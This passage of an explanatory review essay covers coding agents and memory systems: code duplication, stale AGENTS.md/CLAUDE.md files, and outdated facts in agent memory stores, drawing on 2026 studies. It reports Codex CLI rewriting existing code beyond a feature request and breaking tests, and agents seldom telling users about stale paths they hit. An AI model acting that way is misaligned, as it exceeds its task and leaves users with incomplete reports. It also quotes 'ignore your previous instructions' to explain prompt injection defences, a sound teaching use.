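*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through longer projects. For each of 36 programs, an agent builds a first version from a specification, then extends it as new requirements arrive, over three to eight stages (196 in total). Each stage starts without the earlier conversation. Nobody tells the agent how to organise the code, so it has to build on its own early decisions. GPT 5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages.

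As the programs grew, duplication rose by 96%, while the density of wordy code patterns, such as a loop where a built-in function would do, rose by only 0.3%. In one program, Opus 4.7 first wrote a 38-line main function that used a standard Python module to read command-line options. By the eighth and last stage, the function had 240 lines and read seven options by hand, each with its own pair of branches and no shared helper. To change how the program handles a missing value, a developer now has to make the same edit seven times.

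Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' code with 473 human-run Python projects and found it 2.3 times as "verbose". Their measure counts both duplicated and wordy lines, so it doesn't show that agents duplicate 2.3 times as much. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for SlopCodeBench reports the two separately, with duplicates making up 4.7% to 14.6% of the agents' lines and wordy patterns 22.7% to 37.9%. Kapser and Godfrey cite a common estimate of 10% to 15% duplicated code in large systems written by people. The comparison is loose because different detectors give different results, but it doesn't suggest that agents duplicate far more than people do. The duplication in SlopCodeBench stands out more for how fast it grows.

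Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a prompt listing bad coding habits to avoid. Verbosity fell by 28% to 36%, but in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage about as fast as before. GPT 5.5 also passed fewer stages with the prompt (9.2%) than without it (14.8%).

### What happens in working projects

The best-known figures on duplicated code come from GitClear, which sells tools for analysing code, and they vary widely with how duplication is defined. GitClear's *AI Research Background* reports that copied code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18%, a little more than double, based on 211 million changed lines. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), using the same body of data, advertises four times as much cloning. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported an eightfold rise during 2024 in blocks of five or more duplicated lines. These figures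 cover years when most assistants completed lines as a person typed, before agents did much of the coding.

The newest GitClear report, written with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication rose by 81%, and "moved" code, often a sign that someone is turning old code into shared code, fell by 70%. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, was encouraged that duplication had recently grown more slowly.

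These findings are all correlations. Year-to-year comparisons also reflect changes in who writes code and what they are building, and AI-assisted commits (saved sets of changes) made up only a quarter of the total. In January 2026 GitClear found that heavy users of AI wrote four to ten times as much durable code as non-users, but it attributed the gap in part to the kind of people who use AI most, and such differences could also affect the unfavorable findings about AI.

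Code review gives a more direct view. Agents and people usually submit work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on before it is added to the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. In one such comment, a reviewer said the documentation should feature an existing function for evaluating data in batches.

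Farrag found no robust difference between how often reviewers point out existing code to agents and how often they do so to people. This is some evidence, though not strong, that agents aren't unusually prone to missing it. Many of these comments concern conventions rather than reuse. Developers who know the project open many of the agents' pull requests and may catch duplicates beforehand. Duplicates that reviewers miss also draw no comments. Farrag also cites a study by Huang and colleagues of one Python project, crewAI, in which agents often passed up chances to reuse code, yet reviewers responded more warmly to them than to human contributors.

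### Does the duplication do harm?

RepoReuse measures duplication but not whether the two versions later diverge. None of its turns require the agent to fix an existing function, so it can't show whether a fix would miss the second version. The best evidence on divergence comes from code that people wrote.

Juergens and colleagues studied five systems: three at the reinsurer Munich Re, an old Cobol program at a life insurer, and Sysiphus. Their detector found 1,427 groups of clones. In 724 groups, about half, the copies differed in more than names and constants. The researchers asked the systems' developers whether each difference was deliberate, though for the Cobol program they asked about only a sample. The developers said 203 were not deliberate, and 107 of those were faults. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data, and another 44 caused behaviour that users could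 see.

About one clone group in thirteen contained a confirmed fault, and most clones did no damage. But where copies had accidentally diverged, the developers found a fault about half the time. All of these systems had been in daily use for years.

Only 10% of the differences in the Cobol program were accidental, compared with 29% to 37% in the others. Its maintainers said cloning was so common in Cobol that they routinely searched for duplicates with every change. Juergens and colleagues attribute the low rate to this awareness and to their own cautious scoring of a system whose original developers had left. An agent could run the same kind of search in a few seconds before each fix. RepoReuse doesn't test whether agents would do so, but their reluctance to look around in later turns suggests they might not.

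Other studies of human code found less harm from clones. *Frequency and Risks of Changes to Clones* (2011) found that most clones in mature projects rarely change and that few of the inconsistent changes are accidental. In *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016), a case study of three Java systems, 17% of the clones with small differences contained faults. Developers had fixed half of those faults consistently across the copies, which suggests they knew where the copies were. An agent loses that knowledge at the end of a session unless it leaves a note.

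In SlopCodeBench, duplication did little visible harm. The share of duplicated lines had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next stage (−0.04) and a weak one with what that stage cost (0.11). Program length predicted both better. But the next stage usually requires a new feature, which can be added without touching the duplicated code, whereas drift does damage when an old rule changes.

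In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed code after it went into use, across 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Within 90 days, developers reverted (undid) 6.1% of the merged changes from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people, and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were not statistically different from the rate for people. These results count against the claim that agents' code is generally a burden to maintain, even if people gave Codex easier jobs.

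They are weak evidence about drift, though. Kraishan didn't measure duplication, and looked for later problems only in the file each pull request had changed most, by searching for commit messages that mentioned a revert. In the shop, nobody would revert the banner when the gift-card rule changed. The banner was correct when the agent wrote it and became wrong when a different file changed, quite possibly after the 90 days were up.

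Some clones may also be better left alone. Kapser and Godfrey examined the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet and judged that as many as 71% of the clones helped with maintenance. They call this kind of assessment subjective, but their reasons are practical. When a team writes a driver for new hardware, it can copy the driver for a similar device and adapt it. Changing the original to serve both devices would mean testing it again on old equipment. With separate copies, the team can also change the driver for one device without unexpectedly affecting the other.

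A later paper, *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!* (Godfrey and Kapser, 2021), proposes judging each clone by what the developer intended, how risky it is and what someone has done to limit the risk. The second seaborn function does poorly by those standards. Both versions are meant to centre numbers in the same way, so a change to one should nearly always be made to the other, and the agent had no evident reason for keeping them apart. In Linux, developers copied the driver `NCR5380.c` for Atari machines, then copied the Atari version for Sun computers, and each time they named the file they had started from. A maintainer who fixes one of these drivers can follow the references and check whether the others need the same repair.

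## Which does an agent follow when the instruction file and the code disagree?

The Linux developers who copied `NCR5380.c` left a short note of where each copy came from. Teams that use coding agents write much longer notes, because agents keep no memory between sessions. The notes go into an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. For the online shop, it might contain these lines:

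- The free-shipping code is in `checkout/shipping.py`.
- Gift cards count towards the free-shipping total.
- Run the tests before you commit.

The first two lines copy facts already in the code. If a developer moves the code or changes the gift-card rule, the lines stay as they were, and every later session starts from them. The third line is the only record of the team's decision about testing.

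Most instruction files mix the two kinds. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 of these files and found that they most often cover test procedures (75.9%), implementation details (70.8%) and architecture (68.1%). The files grow through frequent small additions, and developers rarely delete anything.

### How often the files fall behind

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for stale lines in 356 public repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history). They used DOCER, a checker Treude had helped build for software documentation such as README pages. DOCER picks out the names of functions, files and scripts in a document, then searches for each name in the code from the day the document first appeared and in the current code. A name counts as stale if it was in the earlier version but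 is missing from the current one. DOCER flagged at least one stale name in 82 repositories (23.0%). In one of them, AGENTS.md still named a conversion script that was no longer there.

The share of stale references was much smaller, at 230 of 18,048, or 1.27%. Repositories had about 50 references on average, and one stale reference was enough for a repository to count as affected. Treude and Baltes also checked 50 of the flagged references by hand and found that 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The typical affected repository had only one flagged reference, so a single false alarm could wrongly include it. DOCER could also miss stale references, because it ignores any that developers added after the first version of the file. Treude and Baltes call their 23.0% a "feasibility signal" and don't offer it as a precise rate.

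Another much-repeated figure comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which examined 441 company repositories and found that developers had committed 73.8% of AI configuration files once and never modified them. Only 217 of the repositories had any such files, and the count includes tool settings and definitions of specialised agents as well as instruction files. A file that nobody has edited can still be correct, particularly if it is new, and the study covered only about 14 months.

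The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, November 2026), which checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. About 5% pointed to something that wasn't there, but many of those were examples or placeholders. After reviewing a sample by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimated that 2.2% of the mentions were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs. About 56% of the real errors were wrong when first written, rather than going out of date later.

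Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 mentions that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time 2.6% went stale, or about one per hundred mentions per month. At that rate, a project with nine mentions, the median, would collect roughly one stale mention a year. The actual number is probably lower, because most of the mentions that went stale did so within a month of being written. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale mentions, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

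### Documents nobody asked for

Agents also add to the number of copies by writing their own documents, and users of several coding tools complained about this in late 2025. Rubanskyi (2025), in *Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 is creating a lot of unnecessary .md*, reported that Atlassian's coding agent sometimes wrote two or three new documents of more than 60 lines each for a code change of about 20 lines. The blog post *How to stop AI agents from littering your codebase with Markdown files* (2025) lists typical file names, such as ARCHITECTURE.md, DECISIONS.md and TEST_RESULTS.md. The next code edit can make a file of test results out of date.

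These are anecdotes about models that now have successors, but a larger dataset shows how much documentation agents handle. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, extracted 3,033 occasions on which agents searched, read or wrote documentation in 557 real coding sessions. Of these, 35.4% involved instruction files, 25.1% involved agents' own working notes, such as plans and verification logs, and 1.3% involved API reference pages. The agents wrote or edited documents 1,401 times and consulted them 1,615 times.

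Models write instruction files too, and these can duplicate the project's existing documents. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), found that instruction files didn't improve agents' success rate and raised the cost of a task by over 20%. But when they removed all other documentation from the projects, the files written by models did help, probably because they mostly restated the documents that had been removed.

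Every extra document is another place to update when the code changes. A user on the forum of the code editor Cursor, in *Claude models WITH CURSOR constantly (& wastefully) generate .md docs files*, concedes that the agent keeps such files up to date but objects to the tokens this uses. But when Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested agents on updating the user documentation of open-source projects in *DoGBench*, they associated 30.1% of the failures with agents that stopped at the first plausible page and left other affected pages stale. In a position paper from IBM, Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) call the result "Markdown Mayhem", after the text format these documents use, and argue that when too many agents update too many files, it becomes unclear which file is authoritative.

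The blog post on littering recommends adding a line to AGENTS.md so that the agent reads a short guide before writing any document. Under that guide, new documents go into one folder, and each file name starts with the date. Readers can then see how old a document is, though the date doesn't keep it current.

### Forty projects with a file that contradicts the code

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do when the file and the code disagree. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests and an instruction file. The code in each project followed one convention throughout, and the file called for another. In one project, the code reported progress with Python's `logging` module, which can label and filter messages, while the file called for the simpler `print`.

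The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, including how to store amounts of money and how to signal errors. Each kind appeared in both directions, so some projects had `logging` in the code and `print` in the instruction file, while others had the reverse. This kept a model's preference for one convention from biasing the results.

Xu and Wu asked each agent only to add a feature, describing the required behaviour without mentioning conventions. Building the feature involved four or five choices between the instruction file's convention and the code's. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project twice unchanged and twice with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence instructed the agent, if documentation and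 code disagree, to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list each inconsistency in its final reply. That made 320 runs, 80 in each column of this table.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs whose final reply named a conflict | 79 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
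| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs with failing tests | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Without the sentence, the agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. The remaining choices matched neither. With the sentence, they followed the code in 91.4%.

Claude Code nearly always noticed the disagreement and followed the instruction file anyway. In one final reply, it listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md". The main exceptions were choices about money and configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time.

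Codex CLI rarely mentioned a conflict. In 20 runs it changed the existing code to match the instruction file, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 files. In one of these runs, the code defined `Column` as an enumeration (a fixed set of named values), but the instruction file called for plain strings. Codex replaced the enumeration, and the project's original tests failed because they could no longer import `Column`.

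### Why would the file win?

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md into a user message at the start of the session, with a preamble stating that the model "MUST follow" the instructions "exactly as written". Codex CLI also delivers AGENTS.md in a user message, but without the capitalized "MUST". The code arrives later, as tool output, when the agent opens a file.

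Developers train models to treat the system prompt and the user's messages as instructions, and tool output as lower-ranking information. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, gives tool output no authority of its own. This ranking is a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides text such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that an agent will read. According to Xu and Wu, the same training leads models to rank a stale line in the instruction file above the code it once described.

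The account led to two predictions: that agents would follow the instruction file even after noticing the conflict, and that the added sentence would reverse this. Both were correct, but the second is weak support for the account. The added sentence was itself an instruction, so any agent that generally obeys its instruction files would have switched to the code, whatever its earlier reason for preferring the file. A more direct test would present the same conventions as tool output and check whether agents still follow them over the code.

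An earlier study, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, comes close to that test. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) wrote ten coding rules in a file called STYLE.md and made the existing code contradict either four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the document on every contested rule, even when the code's practice was better. For instance, the agents calculated money with floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents.

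Claude Code and Codex don't automatically load a file named STYLE.md, so its text most likely reached the model as tool output, just as the code did. If so, the ranking of channels can't fully explain why agents followed the document over the code. The ranking may still have contributed, because the tasks told agents to reread the standard, which may have given it some authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open.

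The document may also have won simply because it was easier to follow. A written rule tells the agent what to do, whereas an agent has to infer a convention from the code. A further comparison by Mohammadi and colleagues supports this. They ran ten trials in each of three conditions, scored 3,385 decisions, and counted how often agents wrote the better of two forms:

| What the agent had | Better form |
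|---|---|
| Code in the better form and a standard that agreed | 100% |
| Code in the better form and no standard | 33% |
| Code in the better form and a standard demanding the worse one | 0% |

Even when nothing contradicted the code, the agents followed it only a third of the time. Xu and Wu didn't run their projects without an instruction file, so some choices they count as following the file may be ones the model would have made anyway.

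Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. Their result supports this for a file that is wrong on every contested point. But if a real file has one stale line among forty good ones, deleting it would also drop the agent from 100% to about 33% on the conventions the file gets right.

### Which side was out of date?

Xu and Wu designed their experiment so that the instruction file was out of date in all 40 projects, but the agents had little way of knowing this. The paper describes no commit history, dates or comments in the projects that would have shown whether the file or the code was older, and the shell commands that Claude Code could run without approval covered Python and its test tool but not git. The conventions gave no hint either, because for each kind of convention, the file's and the code's choices were swapped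 in about half of the projects. A developer who found `print` in the code and `logging` in the file might well conclude that the team wanted to move to `logging`.

The 90.1% measures how strongly agents defer to the file, but it isn't an error rate, because a file can state a new rule that the code doesn't follow yet. Claude Code usually follows the file and tells the user about the conflict, which is reasonable for an agent that can't tell whether the file or the code is newer.

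Codex's rewrites are harder to defend because the user had asked for a feature, not a migration. But the failing tests don't prove that the new code was worse. Even if the team had wanted plain strings in place of `Column`, someone would have had to update those tests.

Real projects contain many rules that the code doesn't yet meet. Besides paths, Ghimire and Damian checked 184 dependency rules, which limit which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) the day they were written. For 26 of those 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file.

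One of the rules forbids new uses of MUI, a library of ready-made interface components, and adds that "we are actively removing it". The project's code imported MUI in 132 places when the rule was written and in 74 at the end of the study. If an agent's instructions included Xu and Wu's sentence, a literal reading would justify importing MUI again. Xu and Wu didn't test a project in which the instruction file was newer than the code, so their experiment doesn't show how much damage the sentence would do there.

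A broken rule isn't always a plan in progress. Another project's instruction file bans a standard Go library for handling JSON, but the code imported it in 107 places at both the start and the end. The rule may be a plan that the team never carried out or has dropped. Ghimire and Damian are cautious about reading the broken rules as targets.

Xu and Wu draw a useful distinction between rules for the agent and descriptions of the code. The authoritative source is different for each:

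| Line in the file | What settles the matter | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| "The free-shipping code is in `checkout/shipping.py`" | the project's folders | the line is wrong |
| "Run the tests before you commit" | the team's decision, recorded in the file | someone broke the rule |
| "Use print() for progress messages" | whichever the team decided last | either side may be out of date |

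Xu and Wu use the third line as their example of a description written as a command. The same wording could equally state a rule that the team adopted yesterday. Ghimire and Damian suggest that developers write down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. A line such as "New code uses `logging`; older modules still use `print`" would leave little to guess.

The second half of Xu and Wu's sentence, the request to list inconsistencies, is useful whether the instruction file or the code is newer. Codex CLI named a conflict in 2 of 80 runs without the sentence and in every run with it. Xu and Wu didn't test the request alone, but a team in the middle of a migration could try keeping the request and dropping the order to follow the code.

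### A test command for a folder that has moved

The main evidence on descriptions that went stale naturally is a November 2026 experiment, *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three lines in the instruction files of active open-source projects that had been correct until a developer moved some code. They planted small bugs in the projects and gave Claude Code 22 tasks fixing them. Each task ran with the stale line, with a corrected line and with no line, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 732 runs.

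| Stale line | Project | Runs that used the old path |
|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | pyflow | 78 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | aghub | 55 of 80 |
| The location of a file | cog | 0 of 84 |

None of the cog tasks required the file that the stale line named, which explains the zero. The result shows that a stale line doesn't divert agents when their task doesn't need the file it names, but it is weak evidence about stale file locations in general.

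The aghub line mattered most when the agent had no other lead. When the bug report named only the general area of the fault, agents searched the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function, Haiku searched the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though the report also gave Sonnet the function's current module.

The agents still fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with a stale line, against 240 of 244 with a corrected one. The main harm was that some checks of the fix silently ran no tests. The pyflow file gave the test command as `pytest tests/ifds`, but the tests had moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`, so the command found no tests and exited with an error. The agents had piped its output through `tail`, which shows only the last lines, and the shell reported that `tail` had succeeded instead of reporting the error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale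 command, the first check ran no tests.

Sonnet normally detected the problem and tried again. It used 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one, although this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With the line removed, Sonnet also used 7.8 calls, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, agents without the line still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, and agents avoided the old paths in every run only when they had the corrected line.

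These results are milder than Xu and Wu's, even though agents used the stale test command in 97.5% of runs, more often than they followed the file in Xu and Wu's experiment. They are milder because a missing folder produces an error or an empty result, which prompts the agent to search for the new one. `print` and `logging` both work, so no error prompts the agent to reconsider, and its choice stays in the finished code.

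The choice of agent also matters. In Xu and Wu's experiment, all the failing tests came from Codex CLI, while Claude Code passed in every run. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested only Claude Code, so they couldn't have seen Codex's tendency to rewrite. They also planted mostly small bugs, and harder tasks might leave an agent less able to recover from a bad start.

Agents were much less likely to tell users about a stale path than about a conflict over conventions. They mentioned the mismatch in their final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs in which they used an old path. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually ran into the missing test folder while checking its fix, and it mentioned the problem in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vaguer, Sonnet ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of the 20 runs. By the end of those runs, it had got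 past the problem and the tests were passing.

No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, and no final reply suggested correcting the stale line. The users had asked only for a bug fix, so leaving the file alone was defensible, but the next session will start with the same wrong line. Developers had overlooked the stale lines too, though they edited the pyflow file twice, the aghub file 4 times and the cog file 13 times after those lines went stale.

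## What happens to facts and plans that agents store and pass on?

An instruction file is usually short enough for the harness to load whole. An agent that works for the same people for months collects notes that are far longer in total. Many systems therefore keep the notes in a separate memory store and fetch a few for each question. Each note is a copy of something a user said or a tool returned, and after a while the store holds several versions of the same fact.

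*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, found that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting or removing it.

### Why a search returns the old version

Most memory stores rely on similarity search. A small model turns each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness does the same with the question, then fetches the notes whose lists are closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

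`similarity(q, n) = (q · n) / (|q| × |n|)`

The formula uses only the question `q` and the note `n`. It has no term for the note's age or for whether a later note has replaced it.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan. An agent stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Then someone asks which team Sagan plays for now. The question names Sagan but no team, so both notes match it about equally well, and incidental differences in wording decide which comes first. The word "now" doesn't help, because neither note contains a date. Mentioning TotalEnergies in the question would bring up the right note, but the person asking would have to know the answer already.

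Murshed took 892 Wikidata facts that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or an organisation's chair, and used 424 to tune the systems and 468 to test them. On the test facts, plain similarity search ranked a stale version first in 53.0% of queries and the current one first in 46.4%. Keyword search did worse, ranking a stale version first in 59.2%. These rates apply only to facts that have changed, since a fact with one version has no stale version to retrieve.

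The obvious fix is to use the notes' dates. When Murshed took the two closest notes and put the newer one first, the current version came first in 92.5% of queries. But 423 of the 468 facts had exactly two versions, so the two closest notes usually included both. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, this method succeeded only 53.3% of the time.

Re-ranking also does not remove the old notes. A harness normally passes several notes to the model, and in 97.4% of queries the top five still contained both the current version and a stale one.

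### The same first result, but different answers

Murshed tested whether the leftover notes matter by giving the top five to two reader models, which turn the notes into an answer. The notes had no dates.

| How the store works | Current version came first | Qwen2.5 14B answered correctly | GLM-4.6 answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Similarity search, newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
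| Look up the name, keep every version | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Look up the name, keep only the latest version | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

Re-ranking doubled the share of queries with the right note on top, yet it made Qwen's answers worse.

The last two rows compare systems that differ only in whether a new version of a fact overwrites the old one. Both match the name in the question against the stored names and sort that subject's notes by date. They returned the same first note for all 468 queries, so a developer who measured only the first search result would have rated them as equal. In the system that overwrites, other facts fill places two to five, while in the other system those places still include old versions of the same fact. Overwriting raised accuracy by 65.6 points for Qwen and 29.5 for GLM.

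Without dates, a reader has little reason to prefer either of two contradictory notes. Qwen seems to have relied partly on their order. When Murshed reversed the order of the notes, re-ranking went from 22.9 points worse than plain search to 13.9 points better, which would fit a model that treats the last note in a list as the newest.

Printing the year next to each note nearly closed the gap between keeping every version and keeping only the latest. Qwen scored 98.3% either way, and GLM scored 95.7% with every version and 97.2% with only the latest. Adding dates is much simpler than deleting notes, provided the dates are right and the store returns them. Mem0, one of the memory systems Murshed tested, returns no date showing when a note was valid.

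In a second experiment isolating the harm from an old note, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026, *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*) gave two small models four numbered notes for each of 74 questions. With the current fact and three unrelated notes, both models answered all 74 correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated note with the old version of the fact, Qwen2.5 7B fell to 33 correct answers and Qwen3 14B to 65. Every error repeated the old value.

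Here the models did know the order, because the prompt explained that higher-numbered notes replace lower ones. The numbers served the same purpose as dates, but the smaller model still did poorly. This may be because the updates in this test are invented. For example, the old note correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the new one names Thomas Kyd. A model that learned the real author in training has a second reason to pick the old note, and Poikarayil and colleagues say their test can't separate the two effects. Murshed's updates were true, so his study is the better guide to ordinary use, although neither study tested the strongest current models as readers.

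### What overwriting requires

Overwriting removes the contradiction before the reader sees it. This only works if the system matches each new note to the fact it already holds and the notes arrive in the right order.

A system can easily tell that two notes are about the same subject when both give the full name. With full names, exact matching put the current version first in 97.2% of Murshed's queries. But people write "Marcelo Ebrard" once and "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard" afterwards. When later notes used such short forms wherever one existed, exact matching fell to 16.9%, because the system filed the updates as new facts and left the old ones unchanged. Systems that merge notes with similar enough embeddings fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. The best result with short forms, 91.2%, came from a matcher that applied a complete list of the subjects and their short names to both the notes and the questions.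 Few real stores would have such a list.

The second condition fails when an old report arrives late. If someone forwards last year's team list after the agent has stored this year's, the old list overwrites the new one. When Murshed shuffled the order of arrival, overwriting did no better than plain search (47.2% against 46.4%). A wrong overwrite is in one respect worse than a cluttered store, because the reader sees only the wrong note and has no other version to compare it with. Overwriting only when the incoming note had a later date restored the score to 97.2%, but that rule also failed when he scrambled the dates.

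Murshed also found problems in existing systems when he ran several on 150 of the facts. Graphiti, which marks old facts as invalid instead of deleting them, caught 157 of 179 replacements. But its default search ignored the marks, and the current version came first in only 34.7% of queries. When Murshed put the valid facts first, the figure rose to 83.3%. ERASE, a published method that he rebuilt, has a model edit nearby notes whenever a new one is added. With Qwen making the decisions, it deleted facts about people not mentioned in the new note, and its search no longer returned any version of 13.3% of the facts.

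A mistaken overwrite is also permanent unless the system keeps the old value. *Memory of Memory* (Qin, 2026) proposes a store that shows one current value for each fact and keeps the replaced values as history. On questions about updated facts, using that history to remove outdated text cut stale answers from 19.4% to 10.9%, and the system could still restore an earlier value after a wrong update.

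### Changes that nobody announces

In all these tests, a later note states the new value, but people often don't state it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg at basketball and asks how to recover. If the user then asks for a commuting plan for the week, the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling. But no message after the first one mentions cycling, so the store holds no second version of that fact for the assistant to find by searching or to rank by date.

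Chao and colleagues separate two cases. In the simpler one, the new message concerns the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle talks about setting up the utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the harder one, a change to one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does to the commute. They wrote 400 scenarios, hid each in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three questions about each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best:

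| Type of question | Example | Same fact changed | A related fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | Since the user rides every day, can you make a maintenance plan? | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

Gemini averaged 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Stronger models have come out since Chao and colleagues ran the test in spring 2026, so these scores are probably out of date and less informative than the pattern of errors. Gemini could usually tell that something had changed when asked directly, but it went along with a question that assumed the old fact was still true.

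Better retrieval would not have solved this. LightMem, the strongest existing memory system tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, and in those cases it still answered wrongly 99.0% of the time. The problem began when the new message arrived, because LightMem found the matching old memory 60.5% of the time but marked only 3.3% of the memories it found as needing an update.

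Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this decision as each message arrives. It also searches for memories on related subjects that the change might affect. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, it scored 68.0%, against 8.7% for the model alone. Most of the gain came on the first two types of question. On ordinary requests, the most common kind in daily use, it scored only 32% and 43%.

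Some scenarios require the assistant to draw a firm conclusion from weak evidence. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later mentions that the dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user has left Portland. But the user might be on holiday, so a memory system could lose a correct fact by deleting the Portland note. An assistant that asked whether the user had moved would fail the test.

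### Memories that depend on other memories

Agents also store conclusions, and a conclusion can go stale when a fact behind it changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, track this by linking each memory to those that rest on it. Suppose an agent has noted that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January, concluded that the hotel suits a trip, and decided to book it. It then learns that the hotel is sold out that night. PACMI gives every memory one of four labels and follows the links outward from the fact that changed:

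| Memory | Label after the update |
|---|---|
| Hotel X has rooms on 10 January | superseded |
| Hotel X suits the trip | needs verification |
| Book Hotel X | historical only |
| A similar note about another hotel | active |

The last row shows the advantage over similarity search. A note about another hotel may look much like the stale one, but it stays in use because nothing links the two.

On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. It's less clear that following the links helped. When Wang and colleagues switched that step off, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.0574). Switching off a separate step, which checks whether a question assumes a superseded fact, had a much larger effect. PACMI then got 50 of 100 such questions wrong instead of 3. Each case had only six old memories, and the answering model nearly always had the new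 evidence alongside them, so it could often answer correctly without the labels. The test also supplied the links, whereas a working agent would have to record them itself.

In the same test, a system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which keeps the old text, answered all of them correctly.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a language model record the links. In their simulation, an assistant receives facts about ports, factories and suppliers, stores yes-or-no conclusions from them, and later gets corrections to some of the facts. The assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly when a fact was corrected but a stale conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6% when the conclusion was removed.

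Only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact were wrong. For example, an order that needs either of two ports to be open can still go ahead if one closes. Because of this, the model's links didn't have to be complete. For the longest chains of reasoning, they covered just half of the true dependencies, but following them still reached at least 95% of the stale conclusions, compared with about two thirds for the same number of links chosen at random. One of the models used about 100,000 tokens per run to record the links, which saved only about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of repair work. The saving also depends on conclusions having more than one source of support. On a public benchmark where each lookup feeds the next, a changed fact altered nearly every conclusion after it.

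### A total without the items behind it

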